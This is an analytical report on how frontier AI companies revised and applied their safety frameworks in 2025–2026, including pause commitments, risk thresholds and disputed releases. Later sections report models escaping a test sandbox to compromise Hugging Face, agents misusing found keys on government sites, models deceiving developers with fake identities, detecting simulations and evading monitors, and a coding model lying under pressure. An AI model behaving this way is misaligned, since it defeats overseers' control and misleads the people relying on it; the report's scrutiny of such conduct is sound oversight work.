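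Anthropic added two kinds of publication. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security and safety research, which the company says are not "hard commitments". Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining the total risk from its models and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If the explanation relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must approve the report. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

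Outside review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the new AI research threshold and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers cannot judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether each condition is met, although the trust can also declare a report too heavily redacted.

Some promises to delay remain in an appendix. If Anthropic has a model above the AI research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold the model back until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. It will also delay such a model if it has not yet contained the risk but has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has. Neither condition covers the most likely situation, in which several companies reach the threshold at about the same time and at least one of them is careless.

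### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic mainly argues that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan made the same point when he spoke of competitors "blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of something it expected to happen.

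The 2024 exception already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was careless. GovAI argues that this was not enough because using the exception would tempt the company to claim that its own model added little risk, even when that was untrue. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it will not keep.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to decide that its models had not crossed high thresholds, because declaring that one had could bring enormous costs or a pause. In his view, the company could mislead the public about the risk without anyone lying, because the tests were often unclear. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests but longer laboratory studies had uncertain results. By the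 time a study ended, more powerful models were available.

This is a good argument for making it less burdensome for a company to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. It is a weaker argument for removing the pause altogether, because an outside body could have made that judgement instead. Anthropic says that few organisations are ready to do this. GovAI accepts this but argues that Anthropic could have helped create such organisations by promising to use them.

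### How binding the promise had been

Critics said that Anthropic had let people believe it was bound to pause. GovAI largely agrees, and adds that the company did not correct that belief. Some of the people who held it have since lost trust in Anthropic's other commitments. GovAI was less worried than most about the loss of the pause commitment, partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and partly because of the exception.

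The policy's text supports the critics more than Karnofsky's account suggests. He described the old commitments to pause as implied, but in version 2.2 Anthropic wrote that it "will pause training" in the circumstances described above. Anthropic disclosed only in a footnote that a competitor's behaviour could change that. On the other hand, Anthropic had called the policy a living document, and the board could always amend it after consulting the trust.

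GovAI points out that the promise was useful for reasons besides the pause itself. A pause would have shown governments that Anthropic thought the danger was real, and Anthropic would have faced public criticism and perhaps attention from regulators if it broke the promise. If Anthropic instead discloses an unacceptable risk in a risk report and justifies the release, that will probably get much less attention. GovAI also doubts whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the smaller promises that remain.

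None of the additions would stop a dangerous model, so the pause commitment eroded. It was an open revision, because Anthropic announced the change and gave specific reasons. The risk reports are a gain. They cover models used only internally, and GovAI knew of no other developer that explained its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way. The rewrite fits the last section's prediction that companies would keep publishing information while loosening their promises to delay. GovAI suggested promises that Anthropic could still have made easily, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for its most capable releases.

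### Four revisions in five months

Version 3.1 clarified the AI research threshold. "Doubling the rate of progress" could have meant that researchers became twice as productive, or that AI itself improved twice as fast. Anthropic chose the second meaning, which is harder to reach because doubling the effort does not always double the progress. For example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 9. At double the rate, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9, or 81. Anthropic also stated that it could pause whenever it thought best, which was already true.

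Version 3.2 clearly improved the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", an explanation too brief for an outsider to check.

In version 3.4, Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports, as it had already done in its previous report. But it stopped promising the unredacted versions to all staff with regular clearance, saying that some of the information was too sensitive for a growing workforce. At least 200 employees now receive the unredacted versions. Employees are the people most likely to notice a hidden breach, so the change could make such a breach harder to catch, though 200 is still a large number of people who could raise concerns.

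The more important change in 3.4 was to the AI research threshold, which Anthropic meant to catch the start of runaway improvement. Anthropic decided that AI development would not cross the threshold if AI tools made progress much faster but other causes slowed it by the same amount, keeping the overall pace constant.

Anthropic changed the definition when it was already close to the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR reviewed the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the new definition took effect, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The timing looks bad, but Anthropic had publicly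 explained the problem with the old wording, and it let METR check the result when its rules did not automatically require a review. Its actions in November make it even harder to argue that the company was trying to avoid the threshold.

### A threshold met and a delay nobody required

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the AI research threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. Zinner notes that the company has not published the forecasts behind its decision, so outsiders cannot check them.

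Roughly as one would expect from Karnofsky's argument, once crossing the threshold no longer meant a possible pause, Anthropic declared it crossed while the evidence was still uncertain. But the models had also become much more capable since February, so the company might have had to declare it under either policy.

The decision also shows what the February rewrite changed in practice. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed at least enough security to guard against theft by states before training a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress, unless it used the exception that applied when rivals were careless. Under version 3.4, it must do ambitious security research, keep complete logs of its AI development, check its models' behaviour, and produce risk reports with outside review. These duties are substantial, but Anthropic can keep training while it works on them.

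Anthropic still went on to delay training. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said the main reasons were to improve the security of the weights and alignment, meaning how reliably the model follows human intentions and values. He wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a broader step, a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

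Nothing in version 3.4 seems to have required this. The promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead applies only if there is clear evidence that no rival is close, and Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The other promise applies only if there is strong evidence that all such rivals have contained the risk. Anthropic had gone beyond its written commitments, and none of the four patterns covers that case.

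The delay probably set Anthropic back considerably, as Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Anthropic will also test a 14-day wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in legislation.

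A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Outsiders could settle the question with records of how the company used its computers. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators with access similar to an employee's have begun working inside Anthropic, and they may be able to see such records.

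If the delay was real, it weakens part of the case for version 3.0. Anthropic had argued that stopping alone could make the world less safe, and in October Mowshowitz read its filing to investors as a sign that it would not slow down by itself, but a month later it did. It evidently believes that a six-week delay is tolerable, so the collective-action argument works only against longer or open-ended pauses. Investors did not seem to mind the delay either. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a six-month delay.

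There is also evidence that nonbinding goals can lead to work. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. By its own assessment, recorded in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

The November delay served much of the old promise's purpose by giving Anthropic time to improve its security before training a more dangerous model. But the old policy required a set standard to be met before a pause could end, while this delay will end when Anthropic is satisfied. According to Nolan, the company may extend the delay if the model's security and alignment are not good enough by January.

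## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI rewrote their frameworks

Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its promise to pause. Four of its competitors also rewrote their frameworks in 2025 and 2026, usually with shorter explanations and sometimes with none. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded companies' safety practices, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. The institute also stopped collecting evidence for the index in early June, two months before OpenAI halted some of its training. The changes in the frameworks' wording are more mixed than the index's finding suggests.

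### OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its fixed limit on remaining risk and added a marginal-risk clause, which lets it adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with Critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

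OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches conditions to the clause. The company promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, announce any adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade and manipulate people. It now relies on terms of service that restrict political uses and on monitoring for violations after release. Under the new framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. These include that the risk is measurable, that the harm would be immediate or irreversible, and that it would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A propaganda campaign that swung an election might do enormous harm without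 meeting those criteria.

An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn defended the change, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a biological weapon. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, accepts that society has to deal with much everyday persuasion but argues that it could not cope with the Critical level described in OpenAI's first framework. The new arrangement replaces the old test, but its monitoring can only catch a dangerously persuasive model once people are using it, so the commitment weakened on this point even if the old test was a poor one.

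Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that OpenAI had also stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models that someone has trained further for a particular purpose. But he was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework. The new version is stronger on models that might act against their developer's wishes. Once a model reaches the High threshold for hacking, OpenAI must have safeguards against such behaviour before using the model widely inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another outside commentary, calls this part much better than before, but says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

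In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It lists harmful manipulation as a risk category again, along with loss of control over a model. It also covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars in damage from a single incident. It has no clause about rivals, and it commits OpenAI to explain any material change in a public changelog within 30 days. But OpenAI still thinks monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with manipulation, so the pre-release test has not really returned. OpenAI (2026) also describes the older Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the marginal-risk clause still applies to those risks.

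OpenAI's next change will be bigger. In August, the company told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has an incentive to raise the Critical threshold, since doing so would spare it future halts, but it did not change the threshold before applying it to Astra. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements, and on 1 September judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

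OpenAI's first framework would have required the company to score Astra's remaining risk as "medium" or below before releasing it, but OpenAI dropped that requirement in 2025. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear whether that improvement would have brought the risk down to medium, because OpenAI no longer publishes the score.

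### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's version 2.0, from February 2025, had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, for example by doubling the rate of progress seen between 2020 and 2024. Version 3.0, from September 2025, compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that version 3.0 also merged two hacking thresholds into one and removed their numerical benchmarks.

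Numbers like these let outsiders check a company's conclusions. METR could calculate that Anthropic's acceleration was 1.97, just short of two, but nobody could do the same check against "historical rates". In its announcement of version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its thresholds to identify the threats that need the most rigorous treatment. This does not explain why the company removed the number, although it may fairly describe some of the changes. In the company's defence, the doubling was only ever an example.

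Google DeepMind also made its duties after release vaguer. Version 2.0 listed what the company would monitor, including attempts at misuse and the results of continued testing, while version 3.0 refers only to "post-market monitoring". The company used to promise that it "will" update a model's safety case (the argument that the model's risks are acceptable) by attacking the model and revising its account of the threats, but now it "may" do so if monitoring suggests a need. It also replaced the names of three internal councils, including the AGI Safety Council, with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell from the framework which body should review a model.

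The marginal-risk provision was also new in version 3.0. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a phrase about using "marginal risk increases relative to competitors", but those words do not appear on the page it cites. Google DeepMind's actual wording is milder and lists the safeguards on other public models as one of several things to consider. A less noticeable security provision lets the company accept weaker protection of a model's weights than it recommends if that protection matches what others give to similar models.

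Google DeepMind also strengthened its framework in some ways in version 3.0. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped testing for it. Version 2.0 had already covered deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its developers did not intend. Version 3.0 takes a broader but still exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control, and it requires safeguards for some large-scale internal uses.

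The latest version, 3.1, from April 2026, is stricter in several ways. Google DeepMind added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for some risks that are significant but not yet severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks, to guard against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. In a smaller change that may matter just as much, Google DeepMind deleted "for example" from the phrase "if, for example", which introduced version 3.0's conditions for accepting a dangerous model. The conditions now read as requirements.

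But version 3.1 also makes it easier to avoid a new assessment after an update. A material improvement in the model used to be enough to require one, but now the improvement must also threaten the original case for the model's safety. Google DeepMind also has more freedom with its early warnings. It sets an alert level below each critical threshold to give itself time to prepare, and it may now change that level if a model reaches it while still far from the threshold. This is reasonable if the alert level was set too low, but Google DeepMind decides whether it was.

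The new version has a section on governance, but the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside the company could stop a release that its executives wanted.

### xAI and Meta

xAI's changes are easier to judge. In February 2025 it committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In August it wrote only that it "may" give qualified outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. Reading about a filter is no substitute for trying to break it. xAI had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some emergencies, and changed this to "may notify". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no clear justification for these changes, though it cautions that xAI's practice may not have changed with the wording.

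After August, xAI's written commitments no longer required outside testing. xAI added nothing equivalent, so the commitment became weaker. The company had published a fuller framework by mid-2026, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, and so considered the thresholds not really binding.

In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk, according to METR. But a model reached the threshold only if it "would uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so Meta might never have to stop if a competitor's model could do the same thing.

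According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's newer framework explains in more detail how the company identifies risks and works out how they could cause harm. Meta has also added provisions on loss of control. The institute lists Meta among the companies that weakened their promises to pause, but its summary does not quote the old and new clauses, which makes this the hardest of its four findings on pauses to assess.

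### Did companies loosen their rules just before releases?

The table covers the main changes that loosened a commitment and the nearest major model release.

| Company and date | Old wording | New wording | Reason given | Nearest major release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | Release only if remaining risk is "medium" or below | Release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk; may adjust if a rival is less careful | Sharper focus on the most important risks | o3, one day later |
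| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | Test for persuasion before release | Terms of service, and monitoring after release | Better handled outside the framework | o3, one day later |
| Google DeepMind, 22 September 2025 | AI research sped up, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | AI research sped up from "historical rates" | Sharper definitions | Gemini 3 Pro, eight weeks later |
| Google DeepMind, 22 September 2025 | Safety case "will be updated" | Safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary" | None clear | Gemini 3 Pro, eight weeks later |
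| xAI, August 2025 | Outside experts test safeguards | Outside experts may see unredacted publications | None clear | Grok 4, about six weeks earlier |
| Meta, by June 2026 | Stop development if critical risk cannot be reduced | Weaker, according to Future of Life Institute | Not given in the institute's summary | No exact date to compare |

Two of the three dated revisions came before a major release and one came after, which is about what chance would produce. Even if all three had come before, that would happen by chance one time in eight, assuming before and after were equally likely. The result also depends on which models count. xAI released a smaller coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, at the end of August, so its revision also came shortly before a release.

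OpenAI's timing looks suspicious because o3 came out the day after the revision, but o3 may not have needed the new rule. OpenAI wrote in the new framework that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks. If that is right, o3 would have passed under the old rule too. The first model that OpenAI treated as High in hacking came out in February 2026, ten months after the revision. OpenAI did expect to need the new rule, since it wrote that it was "on the cusp" of much more dangerous systems. Given these dates, it may have been planning sensibly or clearing the way early.

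xAI's revision came too late to help Grok 4 through its release, but it did remove a duty that would have applied to later models. None of the revisions in the table looks as much like a change made for a particular model as Anthropic's change to its security standard in May 2025.

### When one company's standard depends on another's

Marginal-risk clauses can weaken safeguards across the industry even if every company applies its clause honestly. Suppose Tarn and its rival Moss have equally capable models with strong biology filters, and an attacker has a 1% chance of getting useful help. If either company weakens its filter, the chance rises to 10%, because attackers will use whichever model is easier to trick.

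Moss weakens its filter to win customers. Tarn then calculates, correctly, that weakening its own filter would add almost nothing to the risk, and weakens it too. A year later, Moss considers restoring its old filter, but because Tarn's is now weak, Moss would lose customers without making anyone safer. Each company can truthfully claim that its own weak filter adds no risk, although together they have made an attack ten times as likely to succeed and neither can reverse that alone.

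Not all of the companies' clauses would work like this. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to, so its standards could move towards the weakest company's but should not reach them. Even then, the next company to compare itself with OpenAI would find weaker standards there. OpenAI must also announce the change, so outsiders would know about it. Under Meta's original wording, a rival's release could mean that Meta's model never reached the threshold, so Meta would have had no exception to announce.

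This danger is so far theoretical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that some researchers worry about such a collective decline, but it identifies no case of it. When OpenAI explained why Astra was safe enough to release, it cited its own safeguards, not a competitor's behaviour.

Companies reply, reasonably, that fixed standards penalise whoever is most careful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. If Moss has no filter, Tarn's strict one mainly annoys biologists with legitimate questions, some of whom will switch to Moss. Attackers will switch too, so Tarn loses money and the world is hardly any safer. Google DeepMind similarly writes in its framework that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them.

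This reply is strongest when the rival's model really is as capable and as easy to obtain. But Tarn would normally judge that itself, and would profit from finding the models equivalent. OpenAI's promise to confirm that the risk has changed helps a little, but OpenAI would also be checking its own claim.

The reply also works only for misuse, where attackers can choose between models. If Tarn's model might sabotage its developers or escape their control, a similar danger at Moss doesn't reduce Tarn's risk. Google DeepMind seems to recognise this. In version 3.0 of its framework, it lists the safeguards on other companies' models as a factor in deciding whether misuse risks are acceptable for release, but not in the equivalent list for models that could accelerate AI research.

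## How rules are read when a model is ready to ship

A company can avoid a safety commitment without rewriting it by deciding, when a model is ready for release, that the commitment does not cover that model. Critics accused xAI, OpenAI and Google of doing this between August 2025 and February 2026. The fullest account of all three disputes comes from Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. The group also made the accusations, so the companies' side comes mostly from the replies it chose to report.

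### GPT-5.3-Codex and a condition nobody could measure

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for hacking ability. The company's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before staff use such a model widely.

OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the model's system card that it was "activating associated safeguards". According to Gallagher, it acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous", explaining that it had meant the misalignment safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

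OpenAI's reading makes some technical sense. A model that can break into a computer but loses track of its task after an hour is less likely to cause serious trouble on its own. But OpenAI could not test for the condition it was relying on. A safeguard that is due only once a company has measured an ability never becomes due if the company cannot measure it. Anthropic's policy at the time had the opposite default, so the safeguard was due if the company could not measure the ability.

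Six months later, OpenAI adopted that default itself. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and it added several safeguards before it had a firm answer. In February it had treated uncertainty as a reason to leave a safeguard out.

An incident in between probably helps explain the difference. In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it was already using for customers would have prevented this. The incident shows why a company might need protection from its own model before any customer has access to it. It does not prove the critics right, because nobody has shown that the safeguards in dispute in February would also have prevented it.

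By September, OpenAI was doing more than the disputed rule required. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, and automated monitors read everything it did, including its written reasoning. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is still unresolved, because no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a release, and it is not yet clear how far courts can do so afterwards.

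### Deep Think and the older model's tests

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model works longer on hard problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. At the time, Google's framework required new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

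The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If so, the public used an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited tests of the older one.

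The two scores overstate the change somewhat. A mode that thinks longer should beat the standard mode even with the same underlying model, so the fairer comparison is with the previous version of Deep Think. Scores on abstract puzzles are also weak evidence of whether a model can help make a weapon.

But Google's first answer did not really address the complaint. The rule, as Gallagher quotes it, depends on how much better the system performs, not on whether the underlying model is new. It could therefore have required a new evaluation even if Google was right about the older model. If extra thinking time makes a system much more capable, tests without it will underestimate what an attacker could get the system to do.

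Google's second answer was better, because if the further evaluations covered dangerous capabilities, the company kept its promise to test and fell short only on disclosure. Outsiders still do not know what the evaluations covered or which model Deep Think used.

Two months later, Google loosened this rule in version 3.1 of its framework, so that a big improvement alone no longer requires a new assessment. Google could have defended the February release much more easily under that wording. There is no public evidence that the dispute led to the change. The new rule also has a sensible rationale, since a model can get much better at puzzles without becoming more dangerous. Still, a company that reads a rule narrowly and then rewrites it to match has weakened it through two changes that each look minor.

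### xAI's limit on lying

Google removed several numbers from its framework in 2025, but xAI added one. In August 2025, xAI set a limit based on MASK, a test that pressures a model to say something false and compares its answer with what it says without pressure. According to Gallagher, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time.

A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company justified the release by saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

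This argument has some merit, because people mostly ask a coding model for programs, and a test built around pressured conversations may not predict how it behaves at that work. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts on its own. Such a model also has to report what it has done, and a programmer who believes a false report that the tests passed may put broken software into use. The timing also counts against xAI. It published the limit a week before the model was due out, when the model must have been almost finished, so it could easily have written an exemption for coding models.

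This is the clearest of the disputes because nobody contests the score and the only question is whether the limit applied. Outsiders could see the problem only because xAI had published both the limit and the score.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" but also puts it just below the threshold. Both can hardly be right, since a model that was honest 49% of the time would have lied in about 51% of its answers, which is over the limit. The figure is most likely the share of answers in which the model lied, and in that case xAI complied.

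It complied by a very small margin. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance can move a score near 50% by about three percentage points in either direction, so a result of 49% does not show that the model's true rate is under the limit. The limit was also lenient, as it allowed a model to lie in almost half of its answers.

### Missing safety reports

OpenAI had used a similar argument about scope in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson who said the model was "not a frontier model", so it would not get a separate card. OpenAI itself said GPT-4.1 beat some of the company's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming.

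OpenAI probably did not break a written promise by releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. The model was not ahead of the industry frontier, so the White House commitments did not cover it. But publishing a card had become normal practice, and OpenAI itself decided which of its models counted as frontier.

OpenAI's practice was much better by the autumn of 2026. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a full system card with tests of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and deception, even though the October release only updated two existing models. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does the same for GPT-6.1 Terra. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives as the launch date.

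The company also kept updating its card for GPT-6 Astra after the release. According to the card's change log (OpenAI, 2026), it corrected the results of a health test that it had set up wrongly, and later added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

There were still gaps in 2026. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 did not cover the Pro version, and Google cited tests of an older model when asked about Deep Think. A card published on launch day also comes too late for outsiders to object before the release. OpenAI gave some warning for Astra, disclosing the possible Critical rating almost four weeks before the release and describing the safeguards two days before.

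### Why OpenAI stopped training

The table lists the occasions between July and September 2026 when OpenAI held back work or a release because of safety.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Why | Link to its published framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| From July, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Its models had compromised Hugging Face | None apparent |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | It could not rule out Critical hacking ability | A halt at the Critical threshold |
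| Late September | Training of its latest models | Its agents had overstepped their instructions on government websites | None apparent |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model showed deception and overstepping in tests | Unclear |

OpenAI wrote in September that the two-week pause it had disclosed in August followed the Hugging Face incident. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the pause to July, before OpenAI had reached any conclusion about Astra, so Astra's rating did not cause it. The rating led to a separate, narrower stop. OpenAI has not always kept the reasons separate. Fortune reports that the company described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

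OpenAI had to interpret its own rule on Critical models in August too. It set out stricter controls on the same day it announced the possible rating, and it stopped only the work that did not yet meet them. The rule requires the company only to specify safeguards before it continues, not to prove that they work, and OpenAI applied it to a model that might have turned out to be below the threshold. A stricter reading might have stopped all work involving Astra until OpenAI had shown that the controls worked. Still, OpenAI's reading put the developer at some disadvantage, unlike the readings in the GPT-5.3-Codex and Grok Code Fast 1 cases.

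OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. When the monitors report a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The people who want to continue therefore have to show that it is safe. NASA was no longer following that rule by the night before the *Challenger* launch.

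Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that a few days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said it would not need one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after staff accidentally gave them an internet connection. Outsiders could not tell which company was right, although Anthropic did delay its own training in November.

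Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that, without a pause, more of its researchers would have left. His point about departures fits the idea that employees are one of the stronger checks on a company. Freedman also thought how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment.

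OpenAI halted training again in late September. It had been reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents, while searching US government websites, did things nobody had asked for. Condon reports that in one case they found keys for software developers and used them to get data from the Department of Education. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. No private information seems to have leaked. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

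OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again. No dangerous-capability rating seems to have prompted either this halt or the one in July, so OpenAI apparently did more than its framework required. But it had published no standard for resuming training, so it alone decided when to end the halt.

### The model that OpenAI withheld

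Two or three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

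OpenAI had held back a model before, in July 2025, when it postponed its open-weight model to do more safety tests. Anyone would have been able to download that model for free. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) notes Sam Altman's reason, that a company cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. OpenAI only delayed that model, but it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have been its best.

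Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes some of the decision's drawbacks for OpenAI. The news came the day before the company's annual developer event, and users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Some people suspected a publicity stunt to make the technology look powerful. Jackson thinks this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because investors had recently reacted badly to talk of unsafe models and OpenAI would have known that.

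The decision is also evidence on the earlier question of whether cost decides which promises a company keeps. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI kept publishing system cards, which is cheap, but it also accepted some very expensive delays, so cost alone cannot explain its choices. But the period was unusual. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and a series of incidents had embarrassed OpenAI, so being trusted was probably worth more than it had been in February, when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex.

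It is harder to say which standard GPT-6.1 Astra failed. OpenAI does not seem to have published a cut-off for deception, and the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, stayed on sale despite problems of its own. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on how GPT-6 Astra behaved in simulations. According to Jackson, the model carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

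OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, describing it as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review, objects that counts from everyday tasks cannot support a general claim about alignment. The institute's results partly support that objection. OpenAI had also disclosed that Astra could sometimes get past its monitors when researchers told it to try, so one of the safeguards behind the release was less reliable than before.

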